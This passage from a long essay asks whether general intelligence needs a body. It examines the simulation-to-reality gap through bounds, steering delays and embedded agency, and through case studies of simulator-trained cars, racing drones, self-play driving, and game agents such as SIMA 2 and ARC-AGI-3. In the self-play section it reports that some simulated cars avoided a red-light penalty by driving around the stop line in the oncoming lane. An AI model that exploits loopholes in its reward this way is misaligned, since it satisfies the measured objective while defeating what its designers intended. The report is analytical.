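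| Error per step | Loss allowed by the classic lemma | Loss allowed by the exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 (more than the maximum of 100) | 90.8 |

Even the exact bound is a worst case. Lobel and Parr show that it can be reached with an example that has only two states, one with a reward of 1 at every step and the other with a reward of 0. In one version of this world, both states last forever, while in the other, the state with reward 1 changes to the state with reward 0 with probability $e$ at each step and never changes back. On a road like that, every departure from the game would be a permanent wreck. On a real road, most departures are more like a gust of wind that pushes the car ten centimetres to the left. Because the loop is closed, the player sees the shift in the next picture and steers back.

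The bound can also greatly overstate the effect of small, steady differences. Suppose the game's tyres grip 1% better than the real ones and nothing in either world is random. The real car ends each step a fraction of a millimetre from where the game would have put it, a difference the player might hardly notice. But total variation here depends only on whether the next states are the same, not on how close they are, so $e$ takes its maximum value of 1 and the lemma guarantees nothing. Lobel and Parr mention results that use other measures of similarity, including one for worlds whose dynamics vary smoothly.

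A car can be dangerous even when its loss in the table is small. If the player sends twenty commands a second, $g = 0.99$ gives it a horizon of about a hundred steps, or five seconds. With an error of 0.0001, the loss is less than 1 point in 100, yet that error allows a fatal mismatch every 10,000 steps, or about every eight minutes. For a horizon of an hour, or 72,000 steps, keeping the guaranteed loss below 10% requires an error of about 1 in 650,000. Even that allows one unrecoverable mismatch in nine hours of driving, which is far too many for a driver.

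The error has to be small only in the states the policy visits. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) proves a version of the lemma in which the guarantee has to hold only for the policy in question. The bound in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses the average error over the states the policy visits, with a constant twice as large. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) writes the difference in value as a discounted sum of one-step errors along the path the policy takes under the true dynamics. A simulator that models skidding poorly can therefore be good enough for a cautious driver but useless for a reckless one, who spends more time skidding.

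### A delay the game did not have

Timing can ruin a transfer even if the simulator's images and tyre grip are accurate. In Legg and Hutter's model, the agent and the environment take turns, so nothing happens while the agent is choosing its action. They don't regard this as a serious restriction, and mathematically it isn't one, because a delay can be written into the environment $\mu$. But it makes delays easy to forget. According to *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, many research environments pause while the agent computes, but commercial video games do not. A real car also keeps moving during the delays in its camera, computer and steering motor.

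Let $x$ be the angle between the direction the car is pointing and the direction it should point. The controller turns the car back at a rate proportional to the error, but it acts on a picture that is $d$ seconds old:

$$x'(t) = -k\,x(t-d).$$

With $k = 5$ per second, an error of one degree makes the car turn back at five degrees a second. Without a delay, the error shrinks smoothly to about 37% of its starting value in 0.2 seconds.

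With a delay, the controller keeps correcting an error that has already gone, so the car swings past the right direction. Whether these swings die out depends on the product $kd$. At the boundary, they neither grow nor shrink, so we can substitute a steady oscillation, $x = e^{i\omega t}$, into the equation, which gives $i\omega = -k\,e^{-i\omega d}$. The left side has no real part, so $\cos \omega d$ must be zero, which first happens at $\omega d = \pi/2$. The imaginary parts then give $\omega = k$. The error therefore dies out only when $kd$ is below $\pi/2$, or about 1.57.

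At $d = 0.1$ seconds, $kd$ is 0.5, and the car overshoots slightly and settles. At 0.4 seconds, $kd$ is 2, and the car swings from side to side about every 1.5 seconds. Each swing is nearly twice as wide as the one before it on the same side, so an error of one degree grows to about ten in a little over five seconds. The controller that drives perfectly in the game does the same calculations in both of these cases, but with the 0.4-second delay it steers the car off the road.

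The failure doesn't show that the controller needed a body. A controller with $k = 2$ would remain stable with a 0.4-second delay, since $kd$ would be 0.8, though it would correct errors more gently. An engineer who knew about the delay could include it in the game from the start, which is one of several ways to narrow the reality gap.

More exactly, Premise 3 requires that, along the histories this policy would produce in the vehicle, the vehicle's responses, including their timing, differ from the simulator's only in ways that the policy corrects or that are rare enough to tolerate. The simulator doesn't have to look real. Lecture slides from Stanford's CS348K course (2025) also recommend simulating only the detail a task needs, and considering what a vehicle needs for seeing separately from what it needs for planning.

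### What an emulation leaves out

Every simulator simplifies the world, and some people think this defeats the argument before anything is measured. Bennett quotes Brooks's statement of the general idea, "The best model of the world is the world itself." A simulator's programmer has to decide what to include, makes mistakes, and leaves loopholes that a clever player can exploit. The physical world has no such programming errors for a robot to exploit. A robot's body also supplies information, since an arm can serve as a ruler and the strain on a motor shows how hard it is working. A simulator reproduces such relationships only if somebody knew about them and programmed them in.

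Loopholes are the strongest part of this objection, because training favors players that exploit them. Suppose a racing game lets cars scrape along a wall without losing speed. A player that has learned to finish laps quickly will probably use the wall at every bend, so its histories will be full of situations the simulator gets wrong, even though the game is accurate almost everywhere else. Tests with careful human drivers would not reveal the problem, because they stay off the wall.

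The lemma covers such players only if the error is small in every state they might seek out. In that case, Lobel and Parr show that the best policy for the simulator, when used in the real world, falls short of the best real-world policy by at most twice their bound. There is no such guarantee if the error is small only on average over states that some other driver visited.

None of this makes a good enough simulator impossible. Legg and Hutter argue that no known law of physics, including those of quantum theory and chaotic systems, prevents a computer from calculating the probabilities of future events to any desired accuracy. The calculation is still extremely hard for some systems. A driving simulator has an easier task. Its rain must affect the pictures and the tyres as real rain would, but the simulator doesn't have to predict where each raindrop will land.

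Real-world practice also has gaps. A car that learned on dry summer roads has never driven on ice. The objection does rule out an argument that starts from just any game, and it explains why practice in the physical world may take less work than specifying everything a simulator would need. This makes a body useful but not necessary, since the missing details can in principle be added to the simulator.

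### A player inside the world it acts on

A deeper objection is that the player itself may change. The calculation with identical responses assumed that the policy $\pi$ stayed fixed throughout. Nothing the player did in the game could affect the computer it ran on, but on the road that computer may be in the boot of the car, where events can damage or change it.

Wyeth and Hutter discuss this problem for AIXI. They call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter, because it treats its own policy as something the environment can't affect. People often compare it to someone playing a video game, who only watches the screen and presses buttons. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two invented characters, Alexei, who plays a video game from outside, and Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy has no guaranteed input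 and output channels, can't hold a complete model of her world because she is smaller than it, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. She can also change herself, on purpose or by accident.

A driving computer in the boot has some of Emmy's problems. A collision can destroy it. A hot day can slow its processor, which lengthens the delay and may push $kd$ past the limit. If thousands of cars run the same software, the player shares the road with copies of itself, which react to one another in ways that scripted game traffic did not prepare it for.

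Copies also cause a theoretical problem for AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI considers only computable environments but is not computable itself. It therefore doesn't consider any environment that contains another AIXI, and the usual guarantees no longer apply. The driving player is an ordinary program, so copies of it don't make the road incomputable.

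Wyeth and Hutter studied a variant they call joint AIXI, which treats its own actions as part of the pattern it predicts. They proved that it can fail to learn even an environment with nothing to observe, in which each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. But the proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. They view another variant more favorably, reflective AIXI, which can consider environments containing agents as powerful as itself but still assumes unlimited computing power. So there is not yet a full theory of agents inside their own world, but this work doesn't show that a game player couldn't act as one.

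People are in Emmy's position too, as the online essay *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* points out, and they drive without having solved her problems. More importantly, being embedded in the world is different from having a body. A program that only answers email from a data centre also runs on a machine that can overheat or lose power. If intelligence requires being part of the physical world, every running program meets the requirement, with or without a vehicle. The objection is therefore no reason to think that general intelligence needs a body. It is right that a simulator can leave out the player, which matters more for a system that has to look after its own hardware for years than for one that drives to the shops.

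Bennett goes further and rejects the idea of intelligent software. He argues that software does nothing by itself, because its behaviour depends on the hardware that interprets it. He calls ignoring this "computational dualism", because it treats software as Descartes treated the mind and hardware as he treated the body. In his view, a claim about how well a policy performs is objective only if it takes into account the machine that runs the policy.

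Bennett's point is compatible with the game-to-vehicle argument because the engineer moves only the cable, so the same program on the same hardware controls first the game and then the car. The point matters if the engineer instead copies the program to a slower computer in the boot, because the extra delay could make the same policy fail. Leaving the computer in a data centre and steering by radio would protect the computer if the car crashed, but the radio link would also add a delay.

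## Controllers trained in simulation and used on real machines

One way to test premise 3 is to train a controller in a simulator, connect it to a real vehicle and measure how far it drives. *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (Bewley, Rigley and colleagues, 2018) reports a test with a car, which drove nine metres on average before the safety driver had to step in.

### Nine metres, then three kilometres

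Their simulator drew winding country roads in a cartoon style. An automatic driver with access to the car's exact distance from the lane centre steered along these roads while random noise pushed the car off course. The researchers saved about 60,000 pictures, each with the automatic driver's steering command at that moment, and trained a neural network to produce the command from the picture alone. The real-world trial was on a 250-metre private lane at 10 km/h, with no other traffic. At that speed, nine metres takes about three seconds. A controller that always steered straight ahead lasted 23 metres.

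The same simulator was good enough once the researchers had dealt with the difference in appearance, although a defender of premise 3 can fairly object that a cartoon is not a realistic simulator. They added about 58,000 real pictures, without steering data, and trained a network to translate real pictures into cartoons and back through a shared internal code. This code represents a left-hand bend in much the same way whether it is drawn or photographed. The controller steered from the code and learned to steer only from the simulator. The car then drove 3 km, or twelve lengths of the lane, without any intervention.

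The researchers also tried simpler remedies. The table compares each controller's steering error on recorded real pictures with its performance on the lane. The error is averaged so that bends count as much as straights.

| Controller | Error on recorded pictures | Metres per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Always steers straight | 0.093 | 23 |
| Trained in the simulator and connected directly | 0.272 | 9 |
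| Same, with real pictures translated into cartoons | 0.234 | 10 |
| Trained on cartoons translated to look real | 0.045 | 28 |
| Trained to give real and simulated pictures similar internal features | 0.071 | 15 |
| Full method | 0.087 | None needed in 3 km |

The controller with the smallest error on recordings needed intervention every 28 metres, while the full method had nearly twice that error and needed no intervention. Tests on recordings leave out the closed loop, in which the controller's actions affect what it sees next, so a small mistake can lead to an image it handles worse. A good score on recorded driving is therefore weak evidence for premise 3.

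Bewley and colleagues also tested the full method on quiet side streets in Cambridge, in sun, cloud and rain, with no other traffic. The car could usually drive when the translation was right, but not otherwise. When the network translated a car into a piece of footpath, the safety driver had to intervene. Almost all the difficulty in this study was in seeing the road, and driving slowly on an empty lane doesn't require a simulator with very accurate physics.

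### Racing drones

Drone racing demands far more of the simulator's physics. Pilots on the ground watch video from the drone's camera through a headset and steer the drone through gates at over 100 km/h. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023), an autonomous drone called Swift competed against three human champions in three-lap races on a track with seven gates. Swift won 15 of 25 races: 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second faster than the best human time.

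The control policy is the only part of Swift that was trained in simulation. Separate software estimates the drone's position, speed and orientation from its camera, a motion sensor and a map of the track. The policy receives 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's state, 12 for the corners of the next gate and 4 for its last command. It returns a thrust and three rates of rotation, the same commands a human pilot gives. It was trained for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.

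The team used real data both before and after training. Before training, they fitted the simulator to their drone. They estimated aerodynamic forces from flights on the race track, copied the quirks of the drone's motor controller from its logs, and modelled the battery, because the same command turns a motor more slowly when the voltage drops. After training, they let the policy fly the real track for three full runs, about 50 seconds in total, while external cameras tracked the drone's true position. The recordings showed how the real drone's acceleration differed from the simulated one, and how far off the onboard position estimates were.

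The corrected simulator adds the first kind of error back in:

$$a(s,c) = a_{\text{sim}}(s,c) + a_{\text{res}}(s,c).$$

Here $s$ is the drone's state, $c$ is the thrust command, and $a_{\text{res}}$ is the average error in the five recorded moments most similar to the present one. If the real drone accelerated 0.5 m/s² less than predicted in all five, the simulator subtracts 0.5 m/s² from its prediction. Between 800 and 1,000 recorded moments were enough. The position errors looked random, so a statistical model generated similar ones for training. After another 20 million simulated steps, the policy was ready to race. A second round of recording and correction made almost no difference.

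To measure how much the correction mattered, Kaufmann and colleagues ran tests in simulation with more accurate aerodynamics, realistic position errors, or both. A policy trained only in an idealized simulator could not finish a lap, and neither could a policy trained with random variations in the physics or a conventional controller that followed a precomputed path. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair, since only Swift had the flight data. When they gave the other controllers the same model of position errors, all of them improved, but only Swift finished the track reliably.

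The uncorrected policy flew the three recorded runs on the real track, so it did better there than these tests might suggest. External cameras gave it its exact position. A policy that had only flown in simulation could therefore fly a real drone at once, provided that the simulator already matched the drone and the position data were nearly perfect. This is the strongest evidence here for premise 3 in close to its original form.

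Swift won 15 of its 25 races even though it could not perceive the other drone, recover from a crash or cope with unfamiliar lighting. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting its opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. The human pilots could carry on after a crash if the drone still flew, but they took about 220 milliseconds to react, against Swift's 40, and felt none of the accelerations that Swift's motion sensor measured.

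Two years later, a drone from Delft University of Technology won outside its developers' laboratory. *MonoRace* (2026) describes the competition, held in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 on an indoor track with 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide. The organizers allowed no external positioning system. The Delft drone won the time trial for autonomous drones and the knockout races against human pilots, but came third in a race between four autonomous drones because it had no way to avoid the others. It completed two laps in 16.56 seconds.

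Its controller learned in a simulator without images. Guido de Croon, one of the developers, explained in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* (2026) that the team used a simplified physics simulator because it ran very fast, and left vision to a separate system. They varied the simulated drone's weight, voltage, drag, sensor noise and propeller condition, so the controller had to learn to fly many slightly different drones. The team still used real data to correct the position estimates, taken from recordings of the drone's own flights, according to Techno-Science's *At 100 km/h, an autonomous FPV drone beats human champions*. Random variation had failed in Swift's simulated comparison, but it was part of this winning system. Whether such variation works evidently depends on what the engineers vary, by how much, and how good the rest of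 the system is.

In the January 2026 rematch between people and machines, MinChan Kim narrowly beat an autonomous drone from the Technology Innovation Institute in a best-of-nine final, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organizers. An Arabic-language report in the Khaleej Times says the score was four all when the drone hit a gate and could not recover. In the same report, Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said that lighting the drone has not trained for can affect its camera, and that turbulence from a nearby drone can disturb its sensors until it loses control. Both are ways a race can differ from practice, whether the practice was simulated or real.

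### A simulator made from real driving

Bewley's team and Swift's began with simulators that people had programmed. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) at comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance software, built their simulator from recordings of real driving in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*. They trained a neural network, called a world model, on up to 400,000 one-minute clips (about 6,700 hours) to predict the next camera picture from the previous pictures and the car's next position. If the policy steers left, the world model generates the view from further left.

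The world model also receives pictures from a few seconds later in the same clip. When the policy strays, the world model can therefore generate a plausible route back to where the human driver ended up, and the policy learns to follow that route. A separate model of the vehicle turns each command into a movement, with varied steering delays, wind and handling. The policy takes two camera views and outputs a desired curvature and acceleration, although the real car used only the steering.

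The team trained a second policy in a simpler simulator that warped real pictures to show the view from a slightly different position. The warping left flaws that grew as the simulated car moved away from the recorded route, and the policy learned to use them as clues to the right command. Those clues would be missing on a real road. To discourage the policy from relying on them, the researchers added noise to the part of the network that processes the pictures, which limited it to passing on about 700 bits per picture. This left little capacity for anything except the lanes, cars and other features that help with driving.

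They compared both policies with a third that had only learned to imitate recorded human driving. The third policy was the best at predicting what human drivers had done, but in MetaDrive, a separate simulator, it settled into the lane in only 5 of 24 tests and completed 8 of 20 lane changes. The two policies trained in a closed loop passed all 24 lane tests and completed 20 and 19 of the lane changes. These results give mixed support to Beaulieu and Kriegman's view that recordings can teach cause and effect. The world model did learn from recordings how the view changes when a car moves, but the driver needed practice in which its own mistakes had consequences, although simulated consequences were enough.

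Goff and colleagues then released both policies to 500 users of openpilot, the company's driver-assistance software, for about two months. The policy trained in the world model steered for 52% of the distance over 40,026 trips, and the one trained on warped pictures for 48% over 47,047 trips. These trials on ordinary roads support premise 3 for lane keeping. They don't show that either policy could drive alone, because a conventional system used radar to control the speed and a person supervised throughout. The percentages measure how often people left the system on, which is only indirect evidence of how well it drove.

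### 1.6 billion kilometres without a car

A simulator can provide far more practice if it doesn't have to render images. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days. They used self-play, with copies of the policy controlling all the cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, so the traffic improved as the policy did. They rewarded the policy for reaching its destination and staying in lane, penalised it for collisions and running red lights, and gave it no examples of human driving. In simulation, the trained policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

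Two of the three benchmarks, nuPlan and Waymax, use maps and situations recorded on real roads by sensor-equipped cars, including errors such as missing traffic-light states and obstacles that appear at the last moment. The policy beat the best specialized systems on all three. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. But each scenario in these two benchmarks lasts 8 to 14 seconds, and mathematical rules control the other cars. The policy also receives the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby vehicles as numbers, which a real car would have to work out from its sensors. The tests show that the skill transfers to simulators the policy never trained in, but not whether it transfers to a real vehicle.

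In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) set out to make that transfer, eventually to a real car in the Estonian city of Tartu. They trained similar but smaller policies on a detailed map of the city. On the main set of routes in CARLA, the third of the benchmarks, their policies scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Apple's. This may be partly because their more experienced policy had 630 simulated years of practice, while Apple's had 9,500.

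Some of the failures came from details of the simulator. It represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, so some cars avoided the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the rest occurred because the two simulators had different rules on whether a car that has already crossed the line when the light turns red must stop, so the same driving could be legal in one and a violation in the other.

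Recent work tries to make this kind of training more like driving a car. Yin et al. (2026) explain in *Pictura* that simulators with realistic pictures cannot run enough copies at once for self-play, so they draw simplified scenes from the driver's viewpoint. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a similar compromise to train controllers directly from pictures, whereas earlier self-play controllers relied on lists of objects. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a controller to a new city by self-play on that city's map. All three reduce the engineering work needed to move a controller from the simulator to a car.

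Learned simulators are also advancing, but a high score for a driver that uses one may be weaker evidence of driving ability than it seems. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) connects a route planner to a world model that reads five frames from a forward-facing camera, and tests it on the benchmark NAVSIM. In NAVSIM, the recorded traffic doesn't respond to the planner's choices. Bewley's table shows that a system can do well on recordings and still drive very poorly. According to *SimScale* (2025), which trains drivers on simulated scenes built from real data, such scenes still need to improve for real-world deployment.

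Other road users may be harder to simulate than the road. A self-play driver learns to drive among copies of itself, which may all settle on habits that no human driver shares. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behaviour one of the main challenges for using self-play drivers on real roads, and uses a model of human driving to reward more human-like behaviour. Apple's researchers found their policy realistic when they compared it with recordings of human driving, but recordings cannot show how people would respond to it.

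### What engineers do before connecting the cable

To close the reality gap, developers do at least one of four things besides connecting a finished player to a vehicle. These affect the argument in different ways, and Premise 3 would be simplest to defend if none of them were needed.

One is to vary the simulator at random. Let $\xi$ stand for everything that varies, such as the car's weight, its grip and the strength of its steering. Instead of getting the highest value $V$ in one simulated world $\mu$, the policy has to do well on average across many:

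$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\!\left[V^{\pi}_{\mu_\xi}\right].$$

For the delayed steering controller with $k = 5$ and pictures that are 0.3 seconds old, the product $kd$ is 1.5, just below the limit of 1.57. If the real car steers 10% more sharply than the simulated one, the product becomes 1.65 and the car goes out of control. Training with steering strengths from 90% to 110% would penalize this controller and favour one with $k$ below about 4.7, which is stable across the whole range but corrects errors a little more slowly.

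Sisask and colleagues varied steering and acceleration by exactly this much. Without the variation, their policies steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress, even though they were only moving from one simulator to another. Bewley and colleagues mention earlier work that varied appearance too, covering simulated surfaces in random colours and textures in the hope that real surfaces would fall within the range. With random variation, most of the claim that the player need only be connected to the vehicle still holds, because nobody has to change the player afterwards or measure the particular vehicle. But someone has to choose the right things to vary, and a player that has mastered one game with fixed physics has not had this training.

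When engineers measure the real machine with instruments and put the results into the simulator, as Swift's developers did, the player still gets no physical practice. Training in that simulator prepares the player for that machine, but perhaps for no other. A commercial flying game would not be enough, however realistic it looked, unless its drone happened to behave like the one on the track.

Learning a correction from real data departs further from the original story. Swift's policy flew the real drone, then trained further in the simulator before it raced. The policy did learn something from having a physical body, as someone who thinks skill requires one could point out, but what it learned was specific to this drone and this track. It could already fly, and its 50 seconds of recorded flight came after 100 million simulated steps. The correction also met the more exact condition in premise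 3, because the errors came from places this kind of policy went.

A system can also adapt during use without changing its program. If it stores earlier observations and commands, it may detect that the car turns more than commanded and steer less. It is still running the same policy the engineer connected, because a policy can depend on everything observed so far. If the system instead changes its program by practising on the vehicle, it is being trained after connection, so the claim that it need only be connected is false.

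### Gravel, snow and banana peels

George Hotz, who founded comma.ai and co-wrote its world-model paper, thinks a robot must learn on the real machine. On his blog, geohot, he considers a two-wheeled robot that has to balance. He grants that his company could probably train it in a simulator and transfer the result, but asks what would happen when it met a bump, gravel, snow, a banana peel or a person trying to knock it over. "Did you put all those things in your simulator?" he writes. As evidence for learning on the device, he cites a robot dog at Berkeley that learned to walk in 20 minutes without a simulator.

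The objection has force because the list of things a simulator leaves out has no end. A simulator with banana peels and wet leaves added could still lack spilled oil. Daniel Yamins, who helped develop a simulator known for its physics, made a related point to Quanta Magazine: "It's much less real than the real world, even the best simulator."

A controller doesn't need separate training for each of these, however. They affect it only by changing what it senses and how the machine responds, and many different things have similar effects. Snow, oil and a banana peel all reduce grip, so a simulator with a wide enough range of grip can prepare a controller for slippery things its programmer never thought of. Nobody can have modelled every stone on a mountain path, but Quanta reports that doglike robots have benefited from virtual training and completed an hour-long hike in the Swiss Alps as fast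 as people do.

The range has to be wide enough, though. Sisask and colleagues gave each simulated car a friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3. A car braking from speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $\mu$ is now the friction coefficient and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h, that is about 14 metres at the lowest friction in that range. On packed snow, with a coefficient of perhaps 0.25, it is about 39 metres. A policy that had learned to brake 20 metres before a junction would stop in time in every simulated world, but on a snowy road in Tartu it would slide through the junction.

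Practice in the real world has gaps too, because a robot that learns on the device discovers a hazard such as a banana peel by slipping on it. A balancing robot can fall over and try again, but a car on a bend may not get a second attempt, and Hotz himself notes that resetting after a failure can cost much more in the real world than in a simulator. Practice on the machine suits lasting changes, such as worn tyres or a new load, because the system has time to learn. For sudden dangers, a simulator has the advantage that crashes do no physical damage.

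In an update to his post, Hotz allows that "sim embodiment can be fine" if the simulator is extremely good, but he thinks building the robot is easier than building such a simulator. His plan for driving starts with training in simulation and moves on to reinforcement learning in the world, partly because nobody can write down a complete reward for good driving, and a driver has to learn among other real agents at some point. His argument supports the practical usefulness of a body more than its necessity, and it is strongest where the simulator has to include people.

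### How far premise 3 holds

For racing drones, premise 3 holds if the simulator matches the machine closely or varies widely enough. Swift needed measurements of its drone and less than a minute of recorded flight to correct the simulator. For a slow car on an empty lane, the premise holds after about 58,000 unlabelled pictures. On public roads, it holds for steering under human supervision, using a simulator based on thousands of hours of real driving. None of these experiments put a simulation-trained driver in sole charge of a car in traffic, so the premise is still unproven for driving in general. None succeeded by simply connecting an ordinary game player to a real machine.

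The drone flying through gates at 100 km/h needed much less real data than the car keeping to its lane, even though the drone's task is difficult. A few equations and a short recording describe the drone and the air well enough, and the policy doesn't have to interpret pictures. A street contains pedestrians, shadows, road works and drivers with their own intentions. The amount of real data needed seems to depend more on how much of the world someone would otherwise have to describe by hand than on how hard the vehicle is to control.

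A system can also need real data without needing a body of its own. Human drivers recorded comma.ai's clips, and Bewley's pictures didn't even include steering commands. Swift's data came from its own flights, but a recording of another pilot on the same track might have worked nearly as well if it covered the same manoeuvres. A critic can still object that somebody's body was needed to make the recordings.

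## From one skill to general intelligence

Even if a program that learned in a game drove a real car safely through traffic, the argument would still need premise 5 to extend the result from driving to the rest of general intelligence. The premise is false if it is read as a claim about skill. A program that drives well may be unable to translate a letter or plan a meal, which is why a program that could only drive would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure.

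The argument needs a different claim, that if driving requires no body, neither does anything else a general intelligence does. This generalizes from one example, so it depends on how typical driving is. Driving seems a good choice because it is a physical skill, and proving theorems should need a body even less. But a driver can manage with pictures as input and three numbers as output, whereas someone tying a shoelace relies on touch and coordinates ten fingers. Even perfect driving without a body would therefore be weak evidence that manual skills don't require one.

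### The argument from definition

One objection to premise 5 is that AGI needs a body by definition. If AGI means a system that can do everything people can, it has to be able to lay bricks, pick fruit and mend pipes. A program that only writes, calculates and talks can't do these things, however clever it is.

The reasoning is valid, but it won't persuade anyone who prefers the cognitive definition of AGI. Even under the broad definition, a system without a body of its own could qualify. Imagine a model trained on text, pictures and videos of people, with no recordings from any robot. An engineer can connect it to any robot, including one it has never controlled, and it operates that robot at least as well as a person with a remote control would. It could then do all the physical work that robots can do, and none of its skill would come from a robot's body. This extends the game-to-vehicle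 argument from one vehicle to every machine. It also suggests asking, of any experiment, how much robot data the system had been given and how much of the control it did itself.

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that AGI cannot emerge without embodiment. They consider the objection that navigation and motor control belong to robotics, while AGI is about learning, planning and reasoning. They answer that the same logic would let one remove vision and language from AGI too, until only abstract reasoning was left. Decades of early AI research showed how much such abstractions leave out. They add that planning depends on physical details. A route is useless if the ceiling is too low or the floor too weak for the machine, and a robot the size of a child needs a different plan from one the size of a truck.

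These examples show that a planner needs information about bodies, but not that it needs a body. A dispatcher who has never driven a lorry can look up the height of a bridge. Tan and Jaiswal reply that descriptions always leave something out. Whether you can eat a banana depends on its ripeness, its owner, your allergies and whether it is made of wax, and nobody could write down every such condition. This is a fair point against a model that learns only from text, but a weaker one against a model that can also see the banana.

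Their definition of embodiment includes sensing and acting in a virtual environment, so a system that learned entirely in simulation could satisfy it. But there is no agreed test for AGI, so recognizing it will depend on expert judgement. They predict that most discerning researchers won't be fully convinced until an AI has successfully controlled a robot for a long time in uncontrolled real-world conditions. That is a prediction about what will persuade people, and a system could have an ability before anyone believed it did. A program that operated the robot by radio could also meet that standard.

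### A pilot without a plane

Philosophers distinguish a general ability from the opportunity to use it. A pilot sitting in a café still has the ability to fly a plane, and a program could likewise have the ability to lay bricks while no robot was connected to it. The broad definition of AGI requires the ability, and a robot supplies only the opportunity. This answers the argument from definition insofar as that argument requires a system to have a body at all times.

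We believe the pilot can fly because she has flown, but a program that has never controlled a machine has no such record. The claim that it could control one is a prediction until somebody connects it to one. Tan and Jaiswal's demand for a real-world demonstration is therefore reasonable, even if the ability doesn't depend on the demonstration.

The pilot also differs from a teenager who could learn to fly but doesn't yet have the ability. If a program can work a robot arm only after an engineer has trained it on 200 recordings from that arm, then before the training it was like the teenager. The difference is a matter of degree, because even a pilot needs some practice when changing to a new type of aircraft. A few minutes of adjustment shouldn't count against a program, but weeks of training on the machine should.

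Nor does the distinction address the causal requirement, since the pilot learned to fly with a body.

### Unfamiliar games

A general game player would be better evidence for premise 5 than any number of separate programs with one skill each. The nearest thing to one is SIMA 2, which the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind built from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small language model that also takes images (*SIMA 2*, 2025). The team trained it further on recordings of people playing games, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results software could check. The team used seven commercial games and three research simulators. The agent receives the screen image and produces key presses, mouse movements and words. This training involved no robot, although the team doesn't list everything in Gemini's original training data.

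The team then tried the agent in games it had not trained on. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, whereas its predecessor had managed only two kinds of task. The team also recruited people who played video games but had never played these. On their first attempts, they succeeded at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample from *ASKA*, a Viking survival game. The team warns against comparing these figures directly with the agent's, because people tended to run out of time and the agent tended to explore badly. People learned so fast that they stopped being beginners after two or three tasks, whereas SIMA 2 needed repeated rounds of practice and retraining in *ASKA*. Its success rate on a fixed set of tasks there, as judged by another Gemini model, rose from less than a quarter to 100%.

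Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks across the ten training environments and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. So in 2025 a model could know a great deal about the world from text and images and still hardly be able to steer a character through a game. It needed practice in acting, though a virtual body was enough for that. But the game-trained agent scored about 8% lower than the original model on a coding test, 15% lower on competition mathematics and almost 20% lower on science questions. The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression, which seems to understate the drop on science questions.

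When a player holds down a key to walk, the game moves the character's legs. SIMA 2 therefore has as much control as a human player, but much less than a walking robot needs. The team suggests that such an agent might one day operate a real robot through a keyboard and mouse. This is a more general form of the game-to-vehicle argument, but the team reports no test of it.

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a system can master a game without being told its aim. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that it has 135 turn-based environments without instructions, and that people with no prior knowledge solved all of them. The score for each level is the ratio of human actions to AI actions, squared and capped at 100%. If a person takes 10 actions and the AI takes 20, the AI scores 25%. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time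 players.

At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for Astra with the Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes observations and actions between a model and a game and manages what the model remembers. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. An October 2026 EconoTimes report said Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter. If Astra had been equally efficient on every level, 62.7% would mean it needed about 26% more actions than the human standard.

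An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% when the official harness discarded its reasoning after each action. It scored 38.3% when OpenAI's own software kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of cutting it off, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels of one game with these settings, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Memory can make such a difference because a policy depends on the whole history. Software that deletes part of that history changes the policy, so the score measures the model and the harness together.

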